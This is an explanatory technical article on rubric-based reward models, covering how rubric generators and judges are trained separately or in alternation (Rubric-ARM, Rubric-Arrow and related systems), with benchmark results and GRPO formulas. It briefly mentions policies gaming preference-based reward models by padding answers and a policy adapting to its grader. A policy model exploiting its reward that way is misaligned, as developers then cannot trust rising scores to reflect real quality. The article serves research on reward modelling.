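# Training a rubric generator and a judge together for reward modelling in non-verifiable domains

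## What is a rubric-based reward model, and where is one needed?

A rubric-based reward model is a pair of language models that grades another language model's answers against written criteria. The rubric generator writes a list of criteria for a good answer to a user's prompt. The judge applies that list to one or two answers and returns a score or a preference. Developers use the results to train the policy, the model that answers users. Earlier work built the generator and the judge separately, but since early 2026 several groups have trained them by turns on the same preference data.

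Such a system is needed because a simpler method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has limits. In that method, the policy produces an answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. The program compares the result with a known solution for a maths problem, or runs test cases for code. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to this method, because a fixed rule is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned score.

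Writing an essay, giving personal advice and following a loosely worded instruction are tasks with no ground truth against which to validate a response. Many different responses can be good, and a single response can be accurate but badly organised. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such tasks non-verifiable domains in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Some tasks are only partly non-verifiable. If a request asks for a character sketch in one paragraph, a program can count the paragraphs but can't verify that the sketch is good.

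### Scores learned from preferences

The usual substitute for an answer key is a reward model, which predicts the answers that people would prefer. Its training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard construction. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number (a scalar), and adjust the copy until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The adjustment relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability:

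P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, as do scores of 102 and 101. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another, and it doesn't show why an answer scored well. Lambert and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure built around these models, a "necessary but opaque tool". The opacity matters because preference-based reward models tend to rely on length, formatting and annotators' biases, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A policy can then earn reward by padding its answers, and the developer can't tell this from the rising score.

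Another option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the answers and explain its verdict. Such a judge needs no preference data and gives readable explanations, but it has biases. Those Wolfe lists include favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and text that the judge model itself produced. A short grading prompt also leaves the criteria for a good answer up to the judge.

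### From a prompt to a score

A rubric makes that standard explicit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs and traces the term to educational measurement. It separates analytic rubrics, which grade each quality on its own scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes/no question. Xu and colleagues write the rubric for a prompt x as a set of criteria c₁ to cₖ. The generator produces these criteria from x alone, so one rubric can be used for every answer to the same prompt.

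*Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one of the systems that train the generator and judge in turns, illustrates the two steps with the question "What is the difference between birding and bird watching?" and two answers. Answer A describes birding as more active and committed, often with record-keeping, and bird watching as more casual. According to Answer B, people bird with their eyes and bird-watch with their ears. A is labelled the better answer. The generator first turned the question into three criteria: one hard rule (an explicit requirement of the prompt) and two principles (general marks of quality). The judge then took the question, the criteria and a single answer, and returned a true/false verdict with a short explanation for each criterion.

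| Criterion (paraphrased) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question about the difference (hard rule) | 3 | true | false |
| Defines both terms clearly and accurately (principle) | 1 | false | false |
| Focuses on the main distinctions, such as activity level or record-keeping (principle) | 1 | false | false |

A weighted average turns the verdicts into a score. With aₖ equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, and wₖ as the weight of criterion k,

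s = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Answer A gets (3 + 0 + 0) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6 and answer B gets 0. A judge that scores each answer on its own is called a pointwise judge.

The same case shows how much the result depends on the generator and the judge. RIFL, another trained rubric system, produced one hard rule and seven principles, including clear organisation, concision and a neutral tone. Under the same weights, its verdicts give answer A 4/10 and answer B 6/10, so B, the false answer, wins. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to surface-level criteria. Judging errors seem to have contributed too, since the judge marked answer A, a single plain sentence, as neither concise nor neutral. The two systems differ in both generator and judge, so one hand-picked case cannot show how much each contributed.

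### Ties, and judging in pairs

Yes/no verdicts produce coarse scores. A hard rule with weight 3 and two principles with weight 1 each allow eight patterns of verdicts but only six scores. For example, an answer that meets the hard rule and only one of the principles gets 4/5, whichever principle it meets. Two answers also tie whenever they receive the same verdicts, even if one meets the criteria far better. Jiang and colleagues counted 140 ties among 488 pairs from InfoBench, a test in which one answer satisfies every stated constraint and the other breaks some. They found 115 ties among 444 pairs from IFBench, another instruction-following test.

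Rubric-Arrow therefore replaces each 1 or 0 with a margin, the judge's probability for "true" minus its probability for "false". A verdict of true at 95% contributes 0.9, and one at 60% contributes 0.2. On InfoBench this raised the number of correctly ranked pairs from 312 to 408, well above the 382 or so expected from breaking ties by coin toss. The IFBench result is weaker evidence that the judge's confidence is a useful signal, because the margins ranked 315 pairs correctly and breaking ties by coin toss would give about 312. Jiang and colleagues instead compared the margins with random probabilities for every pair. This also randomised the ranking of pairs that the yes/no verdicts had already ranked correctly, so it makes the margins look better than a comparison with coin tosses on the ties alone would.

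A pairwise judge avoids ties because it receives the rubric and both answers together and names a winner. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer is a single paragraph, while the other runs to several and drifts into what looks like a quiz question. Two judges without rubrics chose the longer answer for its detail. In Rubric-RM, the paper's system, the generator listed the paragraph limit as a hard rule, and the judge rejected the longer answer for breaking it.

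When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict, so Xu and colleagues query the judge in both orders when they use their pairwise system, Rubric-ARM, to train a policy. Pairwise judging also scales badly, because comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgements, whereas scoring each answer separately takes 16.

Some models do far better at comparing two responses than at scoring each one separately. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-Mini to write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to apply them. Accuracy on IFBench was 66.2% with pairwise judging and 33.6% with pointwise judging. Random guessing would give 50%, so much of the drop is probably due to ties being counted as errors. With the open model Qwen-3-8B in both roles, the average gap between pairwise and pointwise accuracy across their tests was under two points.

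### What the tests measure

Most tests of reward models report preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model picks the labelled winner. RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, pairs one chosen answer with one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. In its Chat section, the answers differ in fairly obvious ways in quality. Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a subtly different instruction. The other two main sections cover safety and reasoning.

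*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer among four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Two of its six sections come up repeatedly in work on rubrics. Precise IF tests whether the reward model detects a broken constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and Focus tests whether it can tell an on-topic answer from one that drifts off topic. Precise IF has only 160 prompts, so a two-point difference between systems amounts to about three prompts.

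RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content when the answers vary in style. *RM-R1* (2025) lists its contents as 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 maths and 228 code samples. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), JudgeBench uses 620 pairs to test whether a judge can identify the factually and logically correct answer.

Two different tests are called IFBench. Peng and colleagues' IFBench (2025) uses answer pairs to test how well reward models judge instruction following. Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, from the same year, uses a set of constraints to test language models directly, and Malik and colleagues took the constraints in Precise IF from it. An IFBench score for a reward model is therefore not comparable with one for a policy. WildBench tests policies on difficult requests from real users in creative writing, planning, maths, information seeking and coding.

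Many of these tests have objectively right answers. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy-based tests because pairwise preferences from people or models bring subjectivity into the target. In Precise IF, for example, programs check the constraints. This makes the labels reliable, but a high average is better evidence that a reward model can catch errors and broken instructions than that it can judge a short story.

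### How the models learn

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. A rubric generator trained this way learns to imitate existing rubrics, but the training objective doesn't measure whether its rubrics help a judge.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs only a score for each output. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every output in a group has the same score, the scores provide no training signal, which is one reason tied scores are a problem.

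Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model in the training loop. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the policy. A reward model can still supply the pairs. Jiang and colleagues use one to score several candidate answers, then pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

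Freezing a model means holding its parameters fixed while another model trains. A frozen judge still uses the rubrics it receives to produce scores, but it doesn't learn from them. In alternating training, one model updates while the other stays frozen, and then they swap.

### From expert rubrics to trained generators

Experts wrote the first large rubric collections. HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. Writing rubrics on that scale is expensive, and they cover only the prompts the experts have seen.

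Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria instead and trained a policy on the resulting scores. They gave o3-mini and GPT-4o about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, each with a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question. A 7-billion-parameter policy then produced 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. They also showed that the scoring formula above reduces to a checkable reward when the rubric has a single criterion with weight 1 and a program replaces the judge.

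On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on plain 1–10 grades from a judge scored 23.9%. Training on model-written rubrics raised this to 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answers and to 35.9% when it had them, slightly above the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Rubrics helped even without expert input, though grading against a reference answer without a rubric reached 31.7%. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main evaluation, so part of the gain there may come from the policy adapting to that grader.

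The rubric writer and the judge in this set-up were both off-the-shelf models that had not been trained on the task. Liu and colleagues then built OpenRubrics, a synthetic dataset for training both. They showed GPT-4.1-Mini a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and instructed it to extract the prompt's explicit requirements as hard rules and to distil the differences between the answers into principles. A language model then judged the same answers using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the preference label. Many of these labels came from models, although Liu and colleagues describe them as human preferences. UltraFeedback, one of the sources, consists of AI feedback, and reward models ranked the answers in the science and medical portions.

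The OpenRubrics instructions also ruled out any criterion that mentions concrete facts, names or events. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues could contain the answer itself, such as the dose of bicarbonate a patient should receive. An OpenRubrics-style rubric can include accuracy as a criterion, as the birding rubric does, but the judge has to determine what is accurate.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen-3-8B separately to make Rubric-RM. The generator learned to write the stored rubrics from the prompt alone, although GPT-4.1-Mini had both answers when it wrote them. The judge learned to reach the labelled verdict given those rubrics. In use, the judge receives the generator's rubrics instead, which were not in its training data.

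## Why train the rubric generator and the judge together?

Rubric-RM's generator and judge learned separately, each by imitating stored examples. Xu and colleagues argue that this separation weakens the reward model. Their system, Rubric-ARM, trains both models on the same measure, whether the judge's final verdict matches the preference label.

A verdict may be wrong because the generator omitted the criterion that mattered, or because the judge misapplied a criterion in the rubric. Comparing the verdict with the label reveals the error, but not which model to correct.

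### Missing criteria and misapplied criteria

One of Xu and colleagues' examples comes from the Chat Hard section of RewardBench. The prompt is a sentence about armed conflict followed by a question about whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. The labelled winner describes thumb wars as a harmless pastime, while the other answer discusses armed conflict. Two reward models that write no rubric failed. RRM-7B didn't resolve whether the question was about war in general and gave no decision, and JudgeLRM chose the armed-conflict answer as "detailed and accurate". Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a hard rule that the response must address whether a thumb war constitutes violence, and its judge then chose correctly. Since the failing models had no rubric, the example is better evidence of the harm from a missing criterion than from a badly written one.

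In another example, the prompt asks about the file-hosting software Nextcloud and requires exactly two paragraphs and the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Both answers have two paragraphs, but only the labelled winner contains "open-source". Rubric-RM's generator listed both requirements as hard rules, but its judge miscounted the winning answer as three paragraphs and rejected it. Rubric-ARM had the same two rules, and its judge detected the missing keyword in the other answer.

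Even in this example, it is unclear whether the judge or the rubric caused the miscount. Xu and colleagues call it a hallucination by the judge in one place and say the rubric confused the judge in another. Rubric-RM's rubric had twelve criteria, compared with eight in Rubric-ARM's, so its length may have contributed.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong verdict that the rubric almost certainly did not cause. A user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM and Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, wrote nearly identical hard rules. ReVeR's judge can run short Python programs, so it counted 16 and 13 occurrences in the two answers and chose the one with 16. Rubric-ARM's judge can only read the answers, and despite its joint training it chose the one with 13 in all three repeats and in both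 answer orders.

### How much accuracy each step costs

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of loss by changing the rubric while keeping the judge the same. The benchmark has 1,147 preference pairs, each with a human-written rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria. Two annotators wrote drafts from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer merged them. Each judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human rubric.

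| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges' average accuracy is 50.4% with no rubric, 56.2% with the model's own rubric and 82.6% with a human one. Replacing the model's rubric with a human one adds about 26 points, over four times the gain from using the model's rubric instead of none. The judges still get about 17% of pairs wrong with a human rubric. Some of those errors come from misapplying the rubric, and others may come from labels on which careful people could disagree, so misapplication accounts for at most about 17 points of lost accuracy in this test.

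Having the model write more criteria doesn't close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight, but stayed at about 57% with its own rubrics, however many it sampled. Its criteria were often the wrong ones. In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB queries in all cases, which isn't feasible. Under the human rubric, the answer had to acknowledge this. The model-written rubric required full coverage and particular libraries, so the judge favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

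A judge can also plainly misapply a rubric. In one case, a human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide one, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation.

The sizes of these losses apply only to difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that had at least one of three features: a complex prompt, a rejected answer that looked better on the surface (for example, one at least 1.5 times as long), or a record of faulty reasoning by other judges. This selection is why some models score below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment also used general-purpose models not trained to write rubrics.

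These results support training the generator more strongly than training the judge, because most off-the-shelf judges did well once they had a good rubric. GPT-4o-mini is the exception at 73.4%, which suggests that misapplying a rubric does more harm in weaker models. Rubric-ARM's generator and judge have only 8 billion parameters each.

### The rubric as a hidden variable

Training a generator directly would require examples of good rubrics, and preference data contain none. Xu and colleagues get around this by treating the rubric as a hidden (latent) step between the prompt and the verdict. Let π(r) be the probability that the generator writes rubric r for a given prompt, and p(r) the probability that the judge picks the labelled winner when it uses r. The chance of a correct verdict is a sum over all possible rubrics:

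P(correct) = Σ π(r) · p(r)

Suppose the generator writes one of two rubrics with equal probability, and the judge is right 90% of the time with rubric A and 50% of the time with rubric B. Together they are right 70% of the time. If the generator learns to write A 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 82%. If the judge instead learns to apply B with 70% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to 80%. Neither change needs a label for the rubric. In practice, GRPO reinforces the generator's sampled rubrics that led the judge to the labelled verdict.

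The formula also gives the strongest reason to train both models. If the rubric doesn't affect the judge's verdicts, p(r) is the same for every r, and the generator has nothing to learn from. A judge that applies criteria faithfully makes good and bad rubrics easier to tell apart, and better rubrics give the judge more relevant criteria to train on. Xu and colleagues compare this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. Joint training also needs little labelling. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier methods of training judges by reinforcement learning relied on repeated judgements from frontier models, whereas the reinforcement learning stage of Rubric-Arrow needs only preference pairs.

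A rubric that recovers the label isn't necessarily a good description of the task, however. Liu and Wang tested this by training ReVeR's generator on the same kind of reward with its judge frozen. Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but agreement with expert rubrics on instruction-following prompts fell from 46.3 to 38.1 F1. F1 combines the share of expert criteria the generator recovers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. Some rubrics replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with generic qualities such as accuracy. The reward gave no credit for ties, and graded qualities separate answers that tie on a yes/no rule.

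### Forerunners that use one model for both jobs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads a prompt with its candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. After a supervised stage, reinforcement learning gives the whole output a reward of 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles and the critique therefore improve together, as in Rubric-ARM, but one model produces both.

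A preliminary experiment in the same paper motivated the design. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it generated itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to a correct verdict raised it to 77.8%. The weaker Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered set. The filter used the test pairs' labels, so these gains show how much good principles could help a judge that had some way of finding them.

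RM-R1, also from 2025, has a similar design in which a single model learns by reinforcement learning to reason about criteria before choosing the better response. Zhang and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version on RubricBench, where it scored 44.6%.

Using separate models to write the rubric and judge the answers has practical advantages. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after reading the answers, so new answers need new principles. A separate generator that sees only the prompt writes a rubric that can be reused for new answers, and a developer can inspect that rubric or give it to a different judge. The developer can also train one model while keeping the other fixed, which isn't possible with a single model trained on a single reward.

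### Training the two models separately

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves on Rubric-RM without joint training, by keeping supervised training and using better examples. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first analyses each answer in a preference pair on the dimensions relevant to the prompt, quoting the passages that support its findings. It then condenses the differences between the two analyses into a short rubric. The pipeline discards any rubric that doesn't lead the model to the labelled verdict. A Qwen3-8B generator learns from 3,000 such examples.

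After the generator is trained, the judge trains on another 3,000 examples using the generator's rubrics. It therefore learns from the kind of rubric it will receive in use, unlike Rubric-RM's judge. This removes one reason for joint training, and does so without reinforcement learning.

CDRRM averaged 85.8% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB with an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. Training the judge raised this to 87.0%. The same base model scored 76.4% without a rubric, so nearly all of the gain came from the generator. The generator also needed little data, since 1,000 examples gave 85.6% and 12,000 gave 86.0%. The argument for this design is that it is simple, because each model trains once on a small fixed dataset.

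CDRRM's generator reads both answers before writing the rubric, an advantage that Rubric-ARM's generator lacks. In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company and one answer broke off mid-sentence, so the generator wrote a hard rule against that. Few people would think of that rule from the prompt alone, and spotting the flaw is already a large part of judging. The 85.8% therefore can't be credited to rubric writing in the narrower sense that Xu and colleagues use.

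ReVeR shows that separate training can also work when the generator sees only the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote rubrics from prompts and judged each answer separately, and Liu and Wang kept the 73% of examples in which the preferred answer scored higher. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter generator and judge to imitate these outputs. ReVeR averaged 68.1% over eleven test columns, compared with 66.3% for the larger Rubric-ARM. It scored higher on IFEval pairs, which test checkable instructions (81.4% to 70.8%), but lower on RewardBench 2's Focus section (75.3% to 89.4%). ReVeR also has a newer base model, a different teacher and a judge that can run code, so its higher average isn't evidence that separate training itself is better.

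### Training only the generator

If most of the loss lies in the rubric, a developer could train the generator and leave the judge alone. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, do this while also training the policy. A single Qwen3-8B model writes both the rubrics and the answers, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B model judges. Training alternates between the two tasks, with 50 steps on each. When the model trains as a policy, the judge's scores are its reward. When it trains as a generator, its reward depends on how far a rubric separates a better answer from a worse one:

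reward = 0.7 × (score of better answer − score of worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

Li and colleagues start from the same hidden-variable idea as Xu and colleagues, but they don't use human preference labels. One of their methods treats an answer from the current policy as better than one from earlier in training. This assumes that training improves the policy. If training made the policy worse, the generator would learn to write rubrics that favour worse answers.

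The argument for freezing the judge is that it scores the same rubric and answer on the same scale throughout training, so any improvement in the reward signal must come from the rubrics. A small judge also pushes the generator towards criteria that are easy to check. The share of criteria that were bare labels fell from 21.9% with an untrained Qwen3-8B to 0.3% after training, and the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One maths rubric put 80% of its weight on a criterion that stated the answer, a maximum area of 144. The judge then only had to look for that number, but the generator had to get it right, because a wrong value would penalise correct answers.

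EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained with the same judge on rubrics from GPT-4.1. Training the generator first and then the policy reached at most 68.3%, so alternating between the two added about one point. The benchmarks measure the policy rather than the reward model, and many of them cover maths, code and factual knowledge.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* takes a similar approach to long research reports, but uses human preferences.

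In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the generator earns reward when its rubric ranks the human-preferred report higher. A language model also rates the rubric for coherence, coverage and relevance. That rating could discourage rubrics that separate two reports for irrelevant reasons, though it depends on what the rating model counts as a good rubric.

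### Leaving the judge untrained

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to training judges at all. They argue that preference data are noisy, that a judge can learn shortcuts specific to its dataset, and that training can weaken the base model's general ability to evaluate. Their system, OpenRS, keeps its standards in a meta-rubric, an editable text that specifies how to write rubrics and which failures are unacceptable. An unmodified language model reads two answers, identifies their differences and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It then scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and the weighted average of these scores decides the winner.

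OpenRS still involves some learning. Reinforcement learning trains a separate model to propose edits to the meta-rubric that raise accuracy on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. This refinement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. Writing the rubric from the prompt alone lowered accuracy to 86.2%, so seeing the answers helps here too.

The main attraction is that a developer can switch to a stronger judge without retraining anything. OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and 82.6% with Qwen3-8B. The smaller judge scored 26.9% on RewardBench 2's Precise IF section, where Rubric-ARM, built on the same 8B model, reports 41.9%. Some of the gap may come from OpenRS's stricter rule, which accepts a preference only if the judge gives it in both answer orders. The rest would fit with small judges benefiting from training.

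Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) builds rubrics without training the generator or the judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a strong model proposes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure removes overlapping criteria and those that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, when a rubric that began with about 7 criteria has about 20.

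RRD also gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the judge's error rate that explains why. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weight, each favours the better answer by an average margin μ with noise variance σ², and the noise in any two has correlation ρ. The limit is then

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ · mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

Twenty uncorrelated criteria provide 20 times as much evidence as one, but if the correlation between them is 0.5, they provide only 1.9 times as much. A long list of similar criteria therefore adds little evidence.

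On JudgeBench, RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3%. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the prompt alone lowered it to 42.9%, so using a rubric can be worse than using none. RRD's gain depends heavily on the sample answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so some of the benefit may come from Gemini's correct solutions shaping the criteria.

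### Different base models and different tests

The headline scores of these systems are not a fair way to rank the designs. The best OpenRS result uses a judge about 30 times the size of Rubric-ARM's, and RRD uses GPT-4o or the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. EvoLM's main result measures the quality of a policy. CDRRM uses the same 8B base model as Rubric-ARM, but its generator reads the answers and its average covers a different set of tests. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM are a closer match because both use Qwen-3-8B and learn from OpenRubrics data, and their generators read only the prompt.

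## How does alternating training work?

Rubric-ARM adds a reinforcement learning stage to the supervised training that Rubric-RM uses. Xu and colleagues vary only one model's output at a time there, to separate rubric errors from judging errors. In the judge phase, the judge applies the same rubric several times, so any difference in reward comes from the judging. In the generator phase, the generator writes several rubrics and a frozen judge applies each once, so any difference comes from the rubrics.

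Training has four steps:

1. Both models learn from stored examples (the warm-up).
2. The generator stays frozen while the judge trains.
3. The judge stays frozen while the generator trains.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on new data, for three rounds in all.

Xu and colleagues released Rubric-ARM in February 2026 and later published it at ICML, a machine learning conference. A group with several of the same members released Rubric-Arrow in May 2026. Rubric-Arrow keeps the four steps but changes the rewards so that the judge can score a single answer.

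### What each model sees

In both systems, the generator receives the user's prompt but no information about the answers. Its instructions closely follow those that GPT-4.1-Mini received for OpenRubrics, including the ban on topic-specific content. The instructions even mention "examples", although the generator gets none.

Rubric-ARM's judge receives the prompt, the rubric and both answers. It is instructed to identify the most important objective criterion, check each answer against every criterion, and then justify a choice and name a winner. No formula computes the choice from these checks, so the judge can name a winner that its checks don't support.

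Rubric-Arrow's judge receives the prompt, the rubric and one answer, and a program calculates the score from its verdicts on the criteria.

| Input | Generator (both systems) | Rubric-ARM judge | Rubric-Arrow judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Rubric | writes it | yes | yes |
| Answers | none | both | one |
| Preference label | no | no | no |

The training program uses the preference label only to calculate a reward. That reward depends on the answers, so over many pairs the generator can learn which criteria tend to separate better from worse answers to a given kind of prompt. Unlike CDRRM's generator, it can't write a criterion in response to a flaw in one particular answer.

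### The joint objective

Xu and colleagues train both models to maximise one quantity:

J(θᵣ, θⱼ) = E₍ₓ, y₁, y₂, o⋆₎ E₍ᵣ₎ E₍c, o₎ [ 1(o = o⋆) ]

where r ~ πᵣ(· | x; θᵣ) and (c, o) ~ πⱼ(· | x, y₁, y₂, r; θⱼ).

- x is a prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and o⋆ is the label that identifies the preferred one. The first average (E) runs over all such examples in the dataset D.
- πᵣ is the generator, θᵣ stands for its parameters, and r is a rubric sampled from it. The second average runs over the rubrics it might write.
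- πⱼ is the judge and θⱼ stands for its parameters. It produces written reasoning c and a verdict o, and the third average runs over these outputs.
- 1(o = o⋆) equals 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

J is therefore the rubric generator and judge's expected joint accuracy in predicting the training preferences. It averages the previous section's sum over possible rubrics across all preference pairs. Xu and colleagues optimise J by reinforcement learning because both the rubric and the verdict are sampled text.

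The objective treats every label as correct, whether it comes from a model, as many do, or from a program. In the instruction-following portion of OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues labelled an answer as preferred if it passed every automatic check and as rejected if it failed any. So part of the reward for a system meant for non-verifiable tasks depends on verifiable constraints.

### The warm-up

Xu and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and judgements, following the Rubric-RM recipe, because an untrained generator and judge would produce many outputs in the wrong format, leaving few usable ones for reinforcement learning to reinforce. The prompts come from four public sources: UltraFeedback, Skywork, Magpie and the synthetic instruction-following set. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote the OpenRubrics judgements, according to Liu and colleagues' settings.

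As in Rubric-RM, the two models learn independently at this point. They start to affect each other in the reinforcement learning stage.

### The judge phase

At the start of each round, the current generator writes one rubric for each training example, and the program stores it. The judge then uses that rubric to judge the example's two answers seven times. Storing the rubrics saves computation because the generator doesn't have to write new ones while the judge trains. Xu and colleagues also shuffle the order of the answers so the judge can't earn reward by favouring a position.

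With r̄ for the stored rubric, the judge's reward and update are:

Rⱼ = 1(o = o⋆) + F

θⱼ ← GRPO(θⱼ; stored rubrics r̄, reward Rⱼ), with θᵣ fixed

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old parameters. F is the format reward, which the judge earns by addressing each criterion with an explanation, adding an overall justification and ending with a decision. Xu and colleagues don't give its size. When all seven judgements have a valid format, F adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect the comparison, so it matters only while some judgements are malformed.

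The format reward makes the judge discuss each criterion, but neither part of the reward checks whether the discussion is correct. If the stored rubric omits the criterion that mattered, the judge still earns full reward by choosing the labelled winner for other reasons.

The judge learns from a pair only when its seven judgements earn different rewards. If it reaches the labelled verdict 90% of the time with a given rubric, all seven verdicts will agree in about 48% of cases. When the format is also valid in all seven, the judge learns nothing from the pair. At 70% accuracy, all seven verdicts agree in about 8% of cases. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs on which the judge is inconsistent.

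### The generator phase

The roles then swap. For each prompt, the generator writes six rubrics, and the newly trained judge applies each of them to the pair once. The judge uses greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, so the same rubric and answers always lead to the same verdict. With o₀ for that verdict, the reward and update are:

Rᵣ = 1(o₀ = o⋆)

θᵣ ← GRPO(θᵣ; frozen judge πⱼ, reward Rᵣ), with the new θⱼ fixed

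A rubric gets a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the labelled winner and 0 if it doesn't. Ideally the reward would be p(r), the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric r, but estimating that with seven sampled judgements per rubric would take 42 judgements per pair instead of six. With only one judgement per rubric, a rubric that makes the correct verdict nearly certain usually gets the same reward as one that makes it only somewhat more likely than the wrong verdict.

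All the criteria in a rubric share one reward. Even if a single criterion decided the verdict, the update reinforces the others too, including any that are redundant or irrelevant. Such criteria become less common only if rubrics containing them lead to wrong verdicts more often than other rubrics for the same prompt.

Xu and colleagues compare this phase to the estimation step in expectation–maximisation, and the judge phase to the step that refits the model. The analogy is loose because an exact estimation step would infer the hidden rubric from the whole example, including the answers and the label. The generator has only the prompt, so it can learn which rubrics work on average for prompts of that kind but not which one explains a particular preference.

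### From rewards to parameter updates

Both phases use GRPO, which converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how an output compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in output i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The update then maximises

average over outputs i and tokens t of min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

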